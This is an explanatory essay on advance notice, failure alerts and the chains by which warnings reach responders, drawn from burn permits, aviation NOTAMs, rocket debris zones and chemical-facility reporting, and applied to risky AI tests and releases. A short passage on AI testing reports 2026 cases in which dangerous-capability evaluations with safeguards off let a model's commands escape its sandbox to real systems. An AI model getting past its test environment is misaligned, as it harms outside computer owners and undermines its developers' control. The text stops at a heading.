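# Advance notice to affected responders before risky AI tests and releases

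## What advance notice is and what it is meant to do

Under the Utah Code, a farmer who wants to burn off the banks of an irrigation ditch must first tell the fire authorities roughly when the burning will happen. The farmer needs neither a permit nor the authorities' agreement if the fire threatens no forest or range land and the weather service has not warned of wildfire conditions. The notice lets firefighters know about the fire before a neighbour reports smoke.

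That call is an *advance notice*, a message sent before a risky activity to people who may have to respond to its effects. The sender is not asking for permission. The recipients are *responders*, meaning anyone who would have to limit the harm if the activity went wrong, such as a fire service, a security agency, a team that handles computer break-ins, the maintainers of a piece of software or an online platform. The condition that makes a notice due is its *trigger* (in Utah, lighting the fire), and the time between the notice's arrival and the start of the activity is the *lead time*. Airports, chemical plants, electricity companies and computer security testers all give such notice. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the question of when they should, because some of their tests and products can cause trouble for people outside the company.

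Advance notice helps responders in two ways, though it doesn't make the activity itself safer. They can prepare, for example by keeping a crew free or equipment close, and they can recognise what they are seeing. In South Carolina, people outside city limits must notify the state's Forestry Commission before they burn yard debris. The commission's fire chief explains in the City of Landrum's *Public Burn Notice* that the system helps staff determine quickly whether a fire they have detected is a wildfire or a legal burn. For decades, people gave notice by calling a toll-free number and leaving a name, address and phone number, which is enough for a dispatcher to match smoke to a known fire.

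### Permission, reports and public warnings

Notice and permission are often required together, which is why people confuse them. During Utah's closed fire season, from June to October, someone who wants to burn a field needs a written permit and must also give notice. Officials may refuse, postpone or revoke the permit if public safety requires it, but they have no such power over the notice, which states what is about to happen. According to the Utah Division of Forestry, Fire and State Lands' *Burn Permits*, some fires need no permit, but the person burning must always notify the local fire department. Failing to do so is a misdemeanour, with or without a permit.

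The same separation holds between countries. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted draft rules for activities in one state that could do serious physical harm in another, and the text appears in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Under Article 6 the state where the activity takes place must authorise it. Under Article 8 that state must also notify the state likely to suffer, hand over the technical information behind its risk assessment, and hold off its decision for up to six months while it waits for a response. Six months of waiting looks a good deal like a veto, but it isn't one. If the two states consult and fail to agree, Article 9 leaves the first state free to go ahead, provided it takes the other's interests into account. A notice can therefore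 come with a pause, and even with a duty to listen, and still leave the decision where it was. (Whether governments should license AI models is a question about permission, and a separate one.)

Advance notice reaches responders before a risky test or release, while they can still prepare, for example by adding staff to a shift. An incident report comes too late for that, but it helps investigators, regulators and other operators learn from what happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by the UK government, includes incident reporting among the ways to manage AI risk. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), its purpose there is “to gather more evidence”.

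Advance notice goes to people whose job is to protect others, unlike a public warning, which goes to people who must protect themselves. The draft articles cover the public separately in Article 13, which requires states to tell people about the activity and its risks and find out their views. A resident needs a short instruction, but a responder needs to know what will happen, where, when and what a failure would look like, and some of that detail may be unsafe to publish. No one can count on the public to react quickly, either. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of decades of research, finds that people almost always let some time pass between receiving an alert and protecting themselves. The delay depends partly on “milling”, in which people check with one another before they act, and on the wish to find family members first.

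### Standing notice, event notice and failure alert

*Standing notice* is information that someone gives once about a lasting hazard and then keeps current. It suits hazards that have no start time. For example, a garden centre that keeps pesticides and fertiliser in a back room presents the same danger to a fire crew on any night of the year, so it is useful to give the fire service a list of what is in the room and correct it when the stock changes. The weakness of standing notice is that it can go out of date. A crew relying on a list that was right three years ago may go in with the wrong equipment.

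An *event notice* concerns one activity planned for a particular time and place, such as the everyday example of the South Carolina debris burn. It goes out of date within hours, which does no harm, but it has to arrive before the activity starts.

A *failure alert* is an immediate message, through a channel agreed beforehand, that a planned activity has gone wrong. The town of Levan in Utah lets farmers burn ditch banks once they have notified the nearest fire department, and Levan Town's *Closed Fire Season* tells them to call 911 immediately if the fire gets out of control. The alert is not strictly advance notice, since the activity has already begun. It belongs with the other two because the sender and the responder have to arrange it in advance, and because it fixes a problem that event notice creates. A dispatcher who knows about a planned burn has a reason to ignore the smoke, which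 can delay the response to an escaped burn until somebody calls. Article 17 of the draft articles similarly requires the state where an emergency occurs to notify the other “without delay and by the most expeditious means”.

### The four links

A notice is useful only if someone sends it, it reaches the right person, and that person understands it while there is still time to act.

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about a scientific rocket campaign from the island of Andøya. But when the largest rocket went up on 25 January 1995, nobody had told the Russian radar crews to expect it. They saw something that resembled an American submarine-launched missile and reported it to Moscow, and within minutes President Boris Yeltsin had the briefcase that controls Russia's nuclear weapons in front of him. Accounts differ on where the notice stopped after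 Norway sent it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) says it never reached Russian officials, most likely because of a bureaucratic error. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* (1999) says Norway had notified Russia and the information got lost in the Russian bureaucracy.

The third link may have been weak as well. Norway had launched 607 research rockets from the range since 1962, and this one was much bigger than its predecessors. The letter gave the rocket's type and its four stages but did not mention that it was unusual, and most of the letter was a warning to ships about where the spent stages would fall. An official who read it could reasonably have assumed it was about another weather rocket. The five weeks of lead time were ample but did not help. The letter also said that the embassies did not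 need to reply, so the Norwegians had no way of finding out that the message had gone astray.

In January 1999 Norway launched another research rocket, again after notifying Russia. The Jamestown Foundation recorded that this time Russian early-warning sensors detected the rocket and confirmed that its path posed no threat, which a military spokesman reported matter-of-factly. Two launches are too few to show why the outcomes differed, and after 1995 the Russians had good reason to pay closer attention to Norwegian notices. But the 1999 launch went roughly as advance notice is meant to work, with the responder seeing the event, knowing what it was and carrying on.

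People who design public campaigns describe persuasion in similar terms. In a twelve-step model that The Communication Initiative, a network for development communication, reproduces, success at each step depends on success at all the steps before it, and a campaign “cannot be stronger than its weakest link”. The arithmetic is harsher than the proverb. Suppose each of the four links holds 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 notices that ought to go out, senders send 900. Of those, 810 reach the right person, 729 of the 810 make sense to that person, and in 656 cases the person can still act. So:

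0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

A chain of four links that each hold 90% of the time holds only about 66% of the time, so it is less reliable than any single link. For the whole chain to hold 90% of the time, each link would have to hold about 97.4% of the time. Many notices also go through a *coordinator*, a body that receives and sorts notices and passes them to the responders who can act. This adds a link. A coordinator that forwards 90% of notices lowers the chain's reliability from 66% to 59%, unless it improves the other links enough to make up the difference, for instance because it knows whom to call.

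Each figure in the multiplication is conditional on the step before. For example, the third 90% is the share of people reached by the notice who understand it.

In practice, the success rate at each step can be far below 90%. For *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues emailed the owners of thousands of websites in early 2017 about security flaws on their sites. The messages had to pass through much the same steps as an advance notice, though the researchers had nothing dangerous planned. One group of 1,548 sites had left their source code files open to anyone. The email to this group included an image that loaded from the researchers' server, which let them see who had opened it. At least 490 owners did (32%). Of those 490, 129 viewed the detailed report (26%), and of those 129, 96 fixed the flaw (74%). Multiplying the three rates gives 6%, which is 96 out of 1,548. Multiplying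 the shares of the whole group (32%, 8% and 6%) would instead give less than 0.2%, because owners lost at one step would be counted again at later steps.

Getting more owners to open the email would have helped more than getting everyone who viewed the report to fix the flaw. If every owner had opened the email, and the additional readers had then behaved like the rest, the total would have risen from 6% to nearly 20%, compared with about 8% if every owner who viewed the report had fixed the flaw. Much of the early loss came from ordinary delivery problems. In the first round, 85% of the messages to addresses beginning with "security@" bounced, and recipients whose mail ran through Google opened the message far less often than others, probably because a spam filter had caught it.

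The emails had a larger effect than the 6% suggests. The flaw was fixed on about 24% of the sites in the group, including some whose owners had read the email but ignored the report. Among similar sites whose owners got no message, 13% were fixed anyway, so the notice made a difference of about 11 percentage points. Stock and colleagues could calculate this only because they had left some owners unnotified for comparison. By counting the notices that made it through every step, a sender can find where the process fails, but not how many sites would have been fixed without any notice.

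The last link can fail even when the first three hold. In a second group, whose sites ran outdated versions of the publishing software WordPress, only about a third of the owners who viewed the report fixed the problem. The researchers wrote to 360 owners to ask why and got 15 replies, too few to generalise from. Some saw no need to fix it, others were not responsible for the site's content or feared that an update would break something, and one had forgotten. A responder may likewise understand a notice but lack the authority, staff or time to act on it. Lead time has to cover passing the message on, deciding what to do, and doing the work.

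### AI models, tests and releases

The AI models discussed here are programs that have learned from very large amounts of data to produce text and computer code. They can also run commands on a computer when their developer connects them to the right tools. A *frontier model* is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers find out what a new model can do by testing it, because they do not program its abilities line by line and cannot identify them by reading its code.

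A *capability evaluation* is such a trial. The evaluations relevant to advance notice test dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. The tester gives the model a task, such as getting into a machine and retrieving a secret string of characters, and counts how often it succeeds. The tester runs these trials in a *test environment*, which developers also call a sandbox, a set of computers that the tester has tried to cut off from outside systems. A *release* makes the model available outside the developer, to selected partners or to everyone. Selected organisations have *early access* when they can use a model before its general release.

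An AI model can harm people outside the company that developed it even if only the company can use it, because tests of dangerous abilities can go wrong. Testers want to know the most the model could do, and a model that refuses to attack anything reveals very little, so developers may run these tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations run this way, on models that included one OpenAI kept for internal use. The model then has an instruction to break in, the tools to attempt it and fewer restraints than a public product would have, so the test environment has to keep its actions from reaching other people's computers. If a tester has misconfigured that environment, or the model finds a way through it, commands meant for a practice target can reach a real one, as they did in several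 of the 2026 cases that Ortutay (2026) collected for the Associated Press in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. A release carries a different risk, since it makes the model's abilities available to people whose intentions the developer does not know.

Three groups might need advance notice. Security agencies are government bodies that protect a country's networks and track threats to them. They can warn others and draw on information that companies lack. Incident responders are teams that investigate break-ins, contain them and help victims recover. Some work inside a single company, and others serve a sector or a whole country, such as ThaiCERT, which published *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Platforms are companies whose services many other people build on or store their work with, such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A platform can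 block an account, cancel a stolen password or fix a flaw in its own systems, often without asking anyone else.

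## How aviation warns of closed runways, rocket launches and weapon tests

Aviation usually gives notice of an event through a *Notice to Airmen* (NOTAM), a short coded message about a temporary condition that could affect a flight, such as a closed runway, a broken radio beacon or a crane near an airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, runs the system there. The main readers of NOTAMs are pilots and air traffic controllers, the responders who keep aircraft away from the hazard.

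### From the airport to the cockpit

The FAA's *Notice to Air Missions (NOTAMs) for Airport Operators* (2022) asks airport operators to make known any condition within five miles of the airport that could restrict or endanger arriving and departing aircraft. An operator planning to close a runway for repairs should talk to the airlines that use the airport as early as possible. It also has to coordinate the notice with the controllers who clear aircraft to land there.

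The operator then writes the message to a fixed pattern, which the FAA's *Section 2. Preparing NOTAMs for Dissemination* sets out element by element. Without its serial number, a closure at Nashville would look like this:

`!BNA BNA RWY 18/36 CLSD 2612031400-2612051359`

The exclamation mark is a code for computers. The first BNA is the location responsible for the notice, and the second is the affected airport. RWY is one of 20 keywords that help readers sort notices by subject, 18/36 is the runway, and CLSD means closed. The two long numbers are the start and end times, written as year, month, day, hour and minute in Coordinated Universal Time, so this closure runs from 14:00 on 3 December 2026 to 13:59 on 5 December. The writer can add a reason, a remark or a daily schedule.

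The notice goes into a national database. The order that governs the system gives the FAA's NOTAM Office final authority over format and has it check notices for compliance around the clock (FAA, 2025). Whoever writes the notice remains responsible for its accuracy and for cancelling it. The sender must also make sure that the affected facilities know about the new notice.

The FAA's *Chapter 5. Air Traffic Procedures*, part of the agency's manual for pilots, allows a NOTAM to go out up to seven days before the activity starts. If an airport without a working control tower submits a runway closure less than 60 minutes ahead, someone must also report it directly to the air traffic facility in charge of that area. Technicians who want to switch off a navigation aid should get approval early enough for a notice to go out five hours before. But managers may not refuse routine maintenance merely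 because there isn't time to give five hours' notice.

Most notices expire at the stated end time. If a runway will stay closed longer, the airport has to cancel the old notice and issue a new one before then. The FAA wants NOTAMs to last 90 days or less where possible. Information about longer-lasting conditions belongs in charts and reference publications.

Federal rules require pilots to familiarise themselves with all available information about a flight before departure, including NOTAMs. Pilots can find the notices on the FAA's website, ask a briefer or use an app. Airline crews get them in a package with the weather and the route. Near the destination, crews also receive the airport's current information broadcast, which can repeat notices of important closures. A crew that knows a runway is closed can prepare to use another, carry fuel for a delay or change the flight plan.

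The same system carries notices of tests that disrupt satellite navigation. In a sample notice in the FAA manual, for a test in Arizona, GPS may be unavailable within a radius of 276 nautical miles at 40,000 feet and above, and 126 nautical miles just above the ground. Pilots learn of the test while planning their flights. If it is under way when a pilot asks to land using GPS, the controller mentions it again and asks what the pilot intends to do.

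### A closure on page 8 of 27

The pilots of Air Canada flight 759 had notice of a runway closure but still nearly landed on four other aircraft. On the night of 7 July 2017, they were flying an Airbus A320 from Toronto to San Francisco, where the airport had closed runway 28 Left. The controller cleared them to land on the parallel runway, 28 Right. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation, the crew expected to see two lit runways and land on the right-hand one. But 28 Left was dark, so the two lit strips were 28 Right and, to its right, Taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off.

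At about 300 feet the crew noticed lights on what they took for the runway, and asked the tower to confirm that they could land. The controller correctly replied that nobody else was on 28 Right. The A320 passed over the first waiting aircraft at 100 feet. The crew then added power to climb away, but the A320 sank to 60 feet above the ground as it passed over the second. AIN's *Notams on the Cusp of Finally Getting Fixed* (2025) puts the gap between the A320 and the second aircraft at an estimated 10 to 20 feet, and Flight Safety Australia's *Missing the message* gives 14 feet.

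The closure notice was on page 8 of the pilots' 27-page flight package. AIN found that it came after 14 less urgent notices, six of them about cranes. Its key words were in bold, and it was marked NEW in red. The closure also appeared in the airport information that the crew called up before landing, at the end of the eighth of 14 unbroken lines of capitals. The first officer couldn't recall the notice. The captain had seen it, and later told investigators that the two had discussed it in Toronto but given it little weight because they expected to land before the closure began. They arrived almost an hour after its scheduled start.

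The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found that the probable cause was the crew mistaking the taxiway for the runway, because their “ineffective review” of the notices had left them unaware of the closure. But the board also found that the way the information was presented to the crew “did not effectively convey the importance of the runway closure information” (quoted in Shahidi, 2019, *Cleaning up the ‘Garbage’*). People tend to remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle, and putting the closure notice in bold type did not make up for its position in the middle.

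Overload was one of several causes. The pilots were also tired and had not tuned the radio guidance that would have helped them line up with the runway. A Boeing 737 crew who landed four minutes earlier also thought the taxiway looked like a runway, but they followed their navigation guidance and landed on the correct runway. Their landing is a good reason to back up a notice with a check that does not depend on anyone's memory.

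In recommendation A-18-24, the NTSB asked the FAA to have human-factors experts review how pilots receive flight information, publish guidance on organising and prioritising it, and work with airlines to apply that guidance. AIN found the recommendation still open in March 2025, more than six years later. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the board, had called NOTAMs “a bunch of garbage that no one pays any attention to”. He later explained that he objected to the irrelevant material that hides important NOTAMs, not to the idea of NOTAMs.

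Crews have missed or misread notices elsewhere too. IFALPA's *NOTAM Reporting Guidance* (2025), from the international federation of pilots' associations, describes a Virgin Australia crew who took off from a closed section of runway at Brisbane in 2022, after the captain decided the relevant notice did not apply. In 2018 a cargo Boeing 747 ran off the end of a runway at Halifax, Canada. Its crew had 98 notices, 37 of them for Halifax, and concluded from them that the longer runway had no lighting or approach they could use, so they chose the shorter one.

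### Four million notices a year

Flight Safety Australia reports 500,000 notices worldwide in 2006, about a million in 2013 and four million in 2018. The FAA (2025) put the yearly figure at more than four million, or about 11,000 a day.

Senders have little reason to hold back, because an unnecessary notice does them almost no harm, while a missing one could get them blamed after an accident. Flight Safety Australia describes organisations that treat NOTAMs as “legal insurance”, so that they can later say the crew had the information. Readers lose time as a result. In a survey that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, began in 2019, 79% of the 1,277 aviation workers who replied, from 75 countries, agreed that the current system was not contributing to safety or efficiency. People with a grievance are probably more likely to answer such a survey, but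 the respondents also considered NOTAMs important to their work.

Deleting out-of-date notices would help only a little. ICAO estimates that it would shrink the database by 20%, according to AIN. If the cut fell evenly, a crew like the one at Halifax would still have nearly 80 notices. Sorting looks more promising. The French civil aviation agency uses an algorithm that groups notices by phase of flight and puts the most important first in each group. The algorithm removes nothing, so a crew can still find a notice it ranked too low. In early 2025, an American task force of officials and industry representatives made 41 recommendations, including writing notices in plain English and adopting rules that let outside firms sort and filter them.

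American aviation relies on the system, despite the complaints about it. In January 2023 a contractor accidentally deleted files while fixing the synchronisation between the main database and its backup. The system went down, and the FAA halted domestic departures for an hour and a half. Two more outages delayed flights in February and March 2025.

The outages sped up work on a replacement, which the FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS)* describes as a single cloud-based service replacing two older systems. The FAA switched to it in April 2026 and shut down one of the older systems, whose core was 40 years old. It planned to retire the other later in the year, according to Lynch's *FAA Completes First Phase of New Notam System*. The new service is meant to fail less often and pass on data almost immediately. It can also accommodate a new format for the notices, but they kept their old format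 after the switch. The NBAA (2026), an association of business aircraft operators, told members beforehand that they shouldn't notice any difference. IFALPA expects ICAO's redesign of the international system in the 2030s.

### Starship and the debris areas

Unlike a planned runway closure, a rocket breakup may never happen, so the FAA uses two kinds of zone for launches. An *aircraft hazard area* keeps traffic away from the launch whether or not anything goes wrong. A *debris response area* lies under the rocket's path. The FAA draws it beforehand, with the help of simulations by the US Space Force, and activates it only if debris might fall. Controllers then move aircraft out of the area and hold or reroute others. This depends on a fast failure alert, which the FAA requires launch companies to give through a hotline.

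SpaceX launched the seventh test flight of Starship, the largest rocket yet built, from Texas at 5:37 p.m. Eastern time on 16 January 2025. It broke up more than eight minutes later and scattered burning debris over the Caribbean. The Wall Street Journal used FAA documents to reconstruct the response, in an article republished by To Vima. The FAA activated the debris areas four minutes after Starship's data began to cut out. SpaceX did not immediately report the failure on the hotline, and confirmed the break-up 15 minutes after the areas were activated. Controllers in Miami first heard about it from pilots who could see the debris, and other FAA officials found out through an internal chat. Two FAA inspectors had gone to SpaceX's mission control to watch the launch, according to ProPublica.

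So the FAA acted on the rocket's last known position and calculations made before launch, without waiting for the company to confirm the break-up. This reduced the effect of the slow call. At least 11 aircraft were inside the closed airspace when Starship exploded, and ProPublica's analysis of flight data shows they cleared it within 15 minutes.

The longer-lasting danger was that aircraft circling outside the area would run out of fuel, since the FAA kept it closed for about 86 minutes. A JetBlue flight, an Iberia flight and a private jet, together carrying about 450 people, eventually went through the zone. The Iberia and private crews declared fuel emergencies, and all three aircraft landed safely. Iberia told the Journal that its aircraft crossed after the debris had fallen, and JetBlue was confident that its flights had avoided any place where people saw or reported debris. Elsewhere,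 two aircraft came so close that a controller had to step in to prevent a collision. The zones also applied only to American airspace with radar coverage, which left a pocket of foreign airspace open to traffic that might have faced the same debris.

SpaceX called the Journal's report misleading and wrote that “no aircraft have been put at risk” and that all debris had stayed inside areas agreed beforehand. Outsiders couldn't check this as of January 2026, when the FAA warned pilots about rocket debris, because neither the company nor the agency had published where the pieces fell. The FAA wrote in that warning, which ProPublica quotes, that debris from past mishaps fell “within or near” the debris response areas, which suggests that some of it landed outside them.

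The FAA gave pilots more warning before the next two launches, both of which also failed.

| Flight | What pilots knew before launch | What happened to air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 16 January 2025 | Not where debris might fall, according to the pilots' union | At least 11 aircraft in the debris areas; closure of about 86 minutes; three flights crossed |
| 8, 6 March 2025 | Coordinates of the debris areas, 1 hour 40 minutes ahead | At least 5 aircraft in the debris areas; closure of about 30 minutes; 18 diversions, 40 aircraft held, 171 departures delayed |
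| 9, 27 May 2025 | A closure extending 1,600 nautical miles from the launch site, in force beforehand | Most traffic already rerouted; 1 diversion and 1 aircraft held for 24 minutes after the failure |

The rocket flights differed in other ways, so the table can't show how much the notice helped. For example, the FAA had SpaceX launch flight 9 outside peak hours, and that flight's upper stage broke up over the Indian Ocean. The FAA expected the early closure to delay more than 175 airline flights by an average of 40 minutes, whether or not the rocket failed.

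The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, remained critical. Astronomy's *FAA warns ‘catastrophic’ spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft* (2026) reports that, by the union's count in October 2025, the FAA activated debris areas within the required 6 minutes 30 seconds for only one of the four Starship flights that needed them, partly because SpaceX was slow to respond. This count is hard to reconcile with the other timings of four minutes for flight 7 and, according to ProPublica, less than two for flight 8. The union may be measuring from an earlier point, or to a later one, when controllers received the instruction.

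The union most wanted earlier information, so that crews could load more fuel, choose another route or delay departure. In its January 2026 warning, the FAA told operators to plan for delays and carry enough fuel to wait. The union's president replied that most of the advice was already standard practice. Shana Diez, a SpaceX executive, has proposed that controllers see the rocket and its likely debris in real time and treat a failure like a weather event. That would speed up the alert, but it would not help a crew already over the ocean with little fuel.

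### The laser at El Paso

On 11 February 2026 the FAA suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso, a Texas city of nearly 700,000 people on the Mexican border. It said the closure would last ten days but lifted it within hours. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had to take other routes.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to an incursion by Mexican cartel drones, which he said the FAA and the military had halted. But three unnamed people told the Associated Press that the FAA shut the airspace because the Pentagon planned to test a laser for shooting down drones before a meeting with the FAA later that month (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*). One of them said the laser was used at some point but didn't say when.

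It is also unclear from the accounts how much the FAA knew. If the two agencies had a meeting planned, the FAA must have known about the laser in general. Yet *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (Ding, 2026) reports that the Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection use it in early February without notifying the FAA. The military has a formal duty to notify the FAA when it takes any action against drones in American airspace. Both reports could be true if the FAA had heard about the plan but not about the particular use. In that case, the FAA couldn't limit a closure to the half hour when the laser would fire and had to keep aircraft away for as long as someone might fire it, which would explain the ten days.

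The FAA did not notify the city separately. El Paso's mayor heard about the closure only after the alert had gone out, and Veronica Escobar, the local member of Congress, said neither her office nor local officials had any warning.

On 26 February the military used the laser to shoot down a drone that looked threatening. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The FAA closed more airspace, this time around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the southeast. In early March the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the laser together at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. The military said the tests would address the FAA's safety concerns.

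### Where each chain broke

At San Francisco, the crew received the notice of the runway closure but did not retain what it said. Sending it earlier would not have helped, and might have made the closure easier to forget.

The failure alert for Starship's seventh flight went out late. The FAA partly made up for the delay by acting on its own information. Crews already in the air understood the warning, but they learned where the danger was too late to load more fuel.

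If Ding's account is right, the chain of notice at El Paso failed at the first step because nobody told the FAA about the use of the laser. It failed there again when the FAA closed the airspace without telling the city.

The notice about the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 never reached the Russian radar crews. They did not know the letter existed and had to rely on a chain of officials to forward it, whereas pilots can look up a NOTAM themselves in a shared database.

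## How hazardous facilities inform the people who would respond

Unlike airports, which mostly give event notice, facilities that store dangerous chemicals mostly give standing notice. In the United States they do so under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Congress passed it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

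### Filing the inventory

American employers must keep a safety data sheet for each hazardous chemical their workers handle. The sheet describes the chemical's dangers, first aid for exposure and how to fight a fire involving it. A facility that holds enough of the chemical must also tell people outside. The general threshold is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), according to the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance, *Chapter 5. EPCRA Sections 311 and 312* (2022). For 355 "extremely hazardous substances", including pure ammonia, the threshold is 500 pounds or less.

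Hazardous facilities report to a state emergency response commission, a local emergency planning committee and the fire department. EPA's *Summary of EPCRA Regulations and Stakeholder Responsibilities* (2022) gives the reporting deadlines.

| Occasion | What the facility sends | Deadline | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acquires an extremely hazardous substance | Notice that it holds the substance | 60 days | State commission, local committee |
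| It acquires any reportable chemical | Safety data sheet or list of chemicals | Three months | State commission, local committee, fire department |
| Every year | Inventory for the previous calendar year | 1 March | State commission, local committee, fire department |
| A reportable release | Phone call, then a written report | Immediately, then within 30 days | State commission, local committee |

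The phone call after a release is a failure alert. The rest is standing notice.

The usual inventory form gives each chemical's name, storage type and location, along with ranges for the largest amount on site during the year and the average daily amount. A crew called out in late February may be relying on figures for a year that ended almost 14 months earlier. A facility has three months to report a new chemical, but federal law does not require an update when the stock of a chemical already on the form doubles.

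The local committee includes elected officials, police, firefighters, health workers, company representatives, community groups and the media. It is supposed to turn the filings into an emergency plan and review it every year. The plan covers evacuation routes, equipment, training, exercises and who warns whom. The fire department can ask exactly where a chemical is and inspect the site. It can then write a plan for the building that includes when to let a fire burn rather than fight it.

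The duty to plan covers far fewer sites than the duty to file, because the committee's plan only has to include sites with extremely hazardous substances. About 663,000 facilities filed inventories in 2020, and about 108,000 of them (16%) held such a substance. EPA does not receive the inventories itself, so it collected these counts from the states in October 2021 for its *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions*. EPA's 2026 estimate was lower, at about 463,000 affected facilities, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Aligns Chemical Reporting Rules With Updated OSHA Standards*.

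Many committees have stopped working. The states counted 2,554 active committees and 635 inactive ones, and did not know the status of another 601, so between 17% and 33% were inactive. A 1994 survey by George Washington University had found 21% inactive, mostly in rural areas. At least 327 committees had no emergency plan, and about 23 states told EPA that they had no operating budget for the programme. Where a committee has lapsed, the fire department still gets its own copy of the inventory, but it may have to do the planning alone.

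### The fire at West

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in the small town of West, Texas. Dispatchers alerted the volunteer fire department at about 7:29. At about 7:51 the ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the warehouse exploded, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injuring more than 260 people. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, estimated that about thirty tons exploded.

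According to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the company reported its ammonia to the fire department, the county committee and the state every year from 2000 onwards. It listed its ammonium nitrate, 80,000 to 120,000 pounds of it, only in the inventory for 2012, which was due less than seven weeks before the fire.

The county's emergency plan did not list the company, although its ammonia alone was enough to require listing. The law exempts fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer, and the county committee thought this exemption covered the whole site. According to the county, the state commission agreed. But the exemption applies only to the inventory, not to the duty to plan for extremely hazardous substances. EPA also reads it as excluding chemicals that the seller blends into fertiliser, as the company did. The misunderstanding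 might have come up at a committee meeting, but the company did not appear on any attendance list in more than 21 years.

The company didn't give notice of individual events either. On 12 February 2013 it burned pallets and brush without telling the nearby school. The principal called 911, but the dispatcher did not identify the fire as a planned burn, and the school moved its pupils to another building for about half an hour. The school district then asked for notice of future burns.

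By the night of the explosion, the fire department had the quantity and location of the ammonium nitrate on file. Some of the firefighters knew it was there, but they did not expect it to explode. They knew much more about the ammonia, which had leaked before and which they had practised for. A career fire captain at the scene told them they lacked the resources to fight the fire and advised them to cool the ammonia tanks. The firefighters were still repositioning their pumps when the warehouse exploded.

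In terms of the four links, someone had sent the notice and it had reached the right department, but the firefighters did not know what it meant for them. Ammonium nitrate doesn't burn, and nobody can reliably predict when it will detonate in a fire. The state's 349-page training manual on hazardous materials mentioned ammonium nitrate twice, both times as an example of a hazard class. A national fire code advised using large volumes of water unless the fire had reached "massive and uncontrollable proportions", and left the crew to decide whether it had.

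A better list would not have fixed every problem with the response. The Chemical Safety Board named seven factors in the responders' deaths, including that nobody took command of the scene. Nobody ordered a general evacuation, and residents watched the fire from their homes, their cars and the street.

Firefighters in Bryan, about 100 miles to the south, had faced a similar fire in July 2009. They learned that a welder had accidentally heated a bin of ammonium nitrate, and they decided not to fight the fire. More than 80,000 people evacuated, and the warehouse burned to the ground without exploding. The local agencies shared a report on the response, mostly within their region. The investigators found no record that the West department received it.

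In May 2014 a fertiliser store burned in Athens, Texas. The local fire department had studied the explosion at West and visited the store several times. It had made the owner remove materials that could contaminate the ammonium nitrate and keep a diesel tractor outside. During the fire, the chief pulled his crews back, the police cleared the surrounding blocks, and nobody was hurt. The store didn't explode, and the chief thought that removing the contaminants had helped. Because there was no explosion, the case doesn't prove that retreating saved lives, but it shows what crews can do if they know that a fertiliser fire may turn into an explosion.

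In 1988, six firefighters died in Kansas City when a trailer of explosives blew up on a construction site. The dispatcher had warned them about explosives there, but the fire department did not know about the trailers because the city engineer did not have to tell it about blasting permits. The city changed that rule immediately.

The 2016 edition of the national fire code gives clearer instructions for ammonium nitrate. Once a fire that could affect the store has grown beyond its first stage, facility staff must not approach it, and the code's guidance tells firefighters to withdraw. A new facility must plan for a one-mile evacuation distance unless an approved analysis supports another figure.

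### The release at Martinez

In the Martinez case, the missing message was a failure alert. From about 9:30 p.m. on Thanksgiving, 24 November 2022, until early the next morning, an oil refinery near San Francisco released spent catalyst, a metal-laden powder left over from refining. The refinery was legally required to notify the county health department and the county's warning system, but health officials said they heard nothing at the time, according to the Office of Representative Garamendi's *Garamendi Stands Contra Costa Residents Following Martinez Refinery Incident*.

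Martinez Refining Company's *Root Cause Analysis Report* puts the release at about 20 to 24 tons. It says the regional air regulator was notified on 25 November and the county health department on 26 November. According to a later department statement in Claycord's *Hazardous Materials Release At Martinez Oil Refinery Contained Heavy Metals*, the main health risk came from breathing in the metals in the hours after the release. Those hours had passed by the time the department was notified. A prompt call would have let officials tell people to stay indoors.

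The refinery and the county also disagreed about how serious the release was. The company wrote that no emergency response was required. Contra Costa Health classed it as a major accident, at Level 2 or higher on the county's warning scale. An operator who sees no emergency may see no reason to call anyone, so it is safer to require notice whenever there is a release than to rely on the operator's opinion of it.

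The lasting harm seems to have been small. A toxicology firm tested the soil for the county and found that the metals posed no added risk to public health, and Contra Costa Health lifted its advice on home-grown produce. But Contra Costa News (2023) reported that the city of Martinez no longer wanted to depend on a call from the refinery, and that its police department had launched its own mass notification system. In November 2023, the county's district attorney and the Bay Area Air Quality Management District (2023) announced a joint civil action against the company, partly over the release.

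### Seveso III and nuclear exercises

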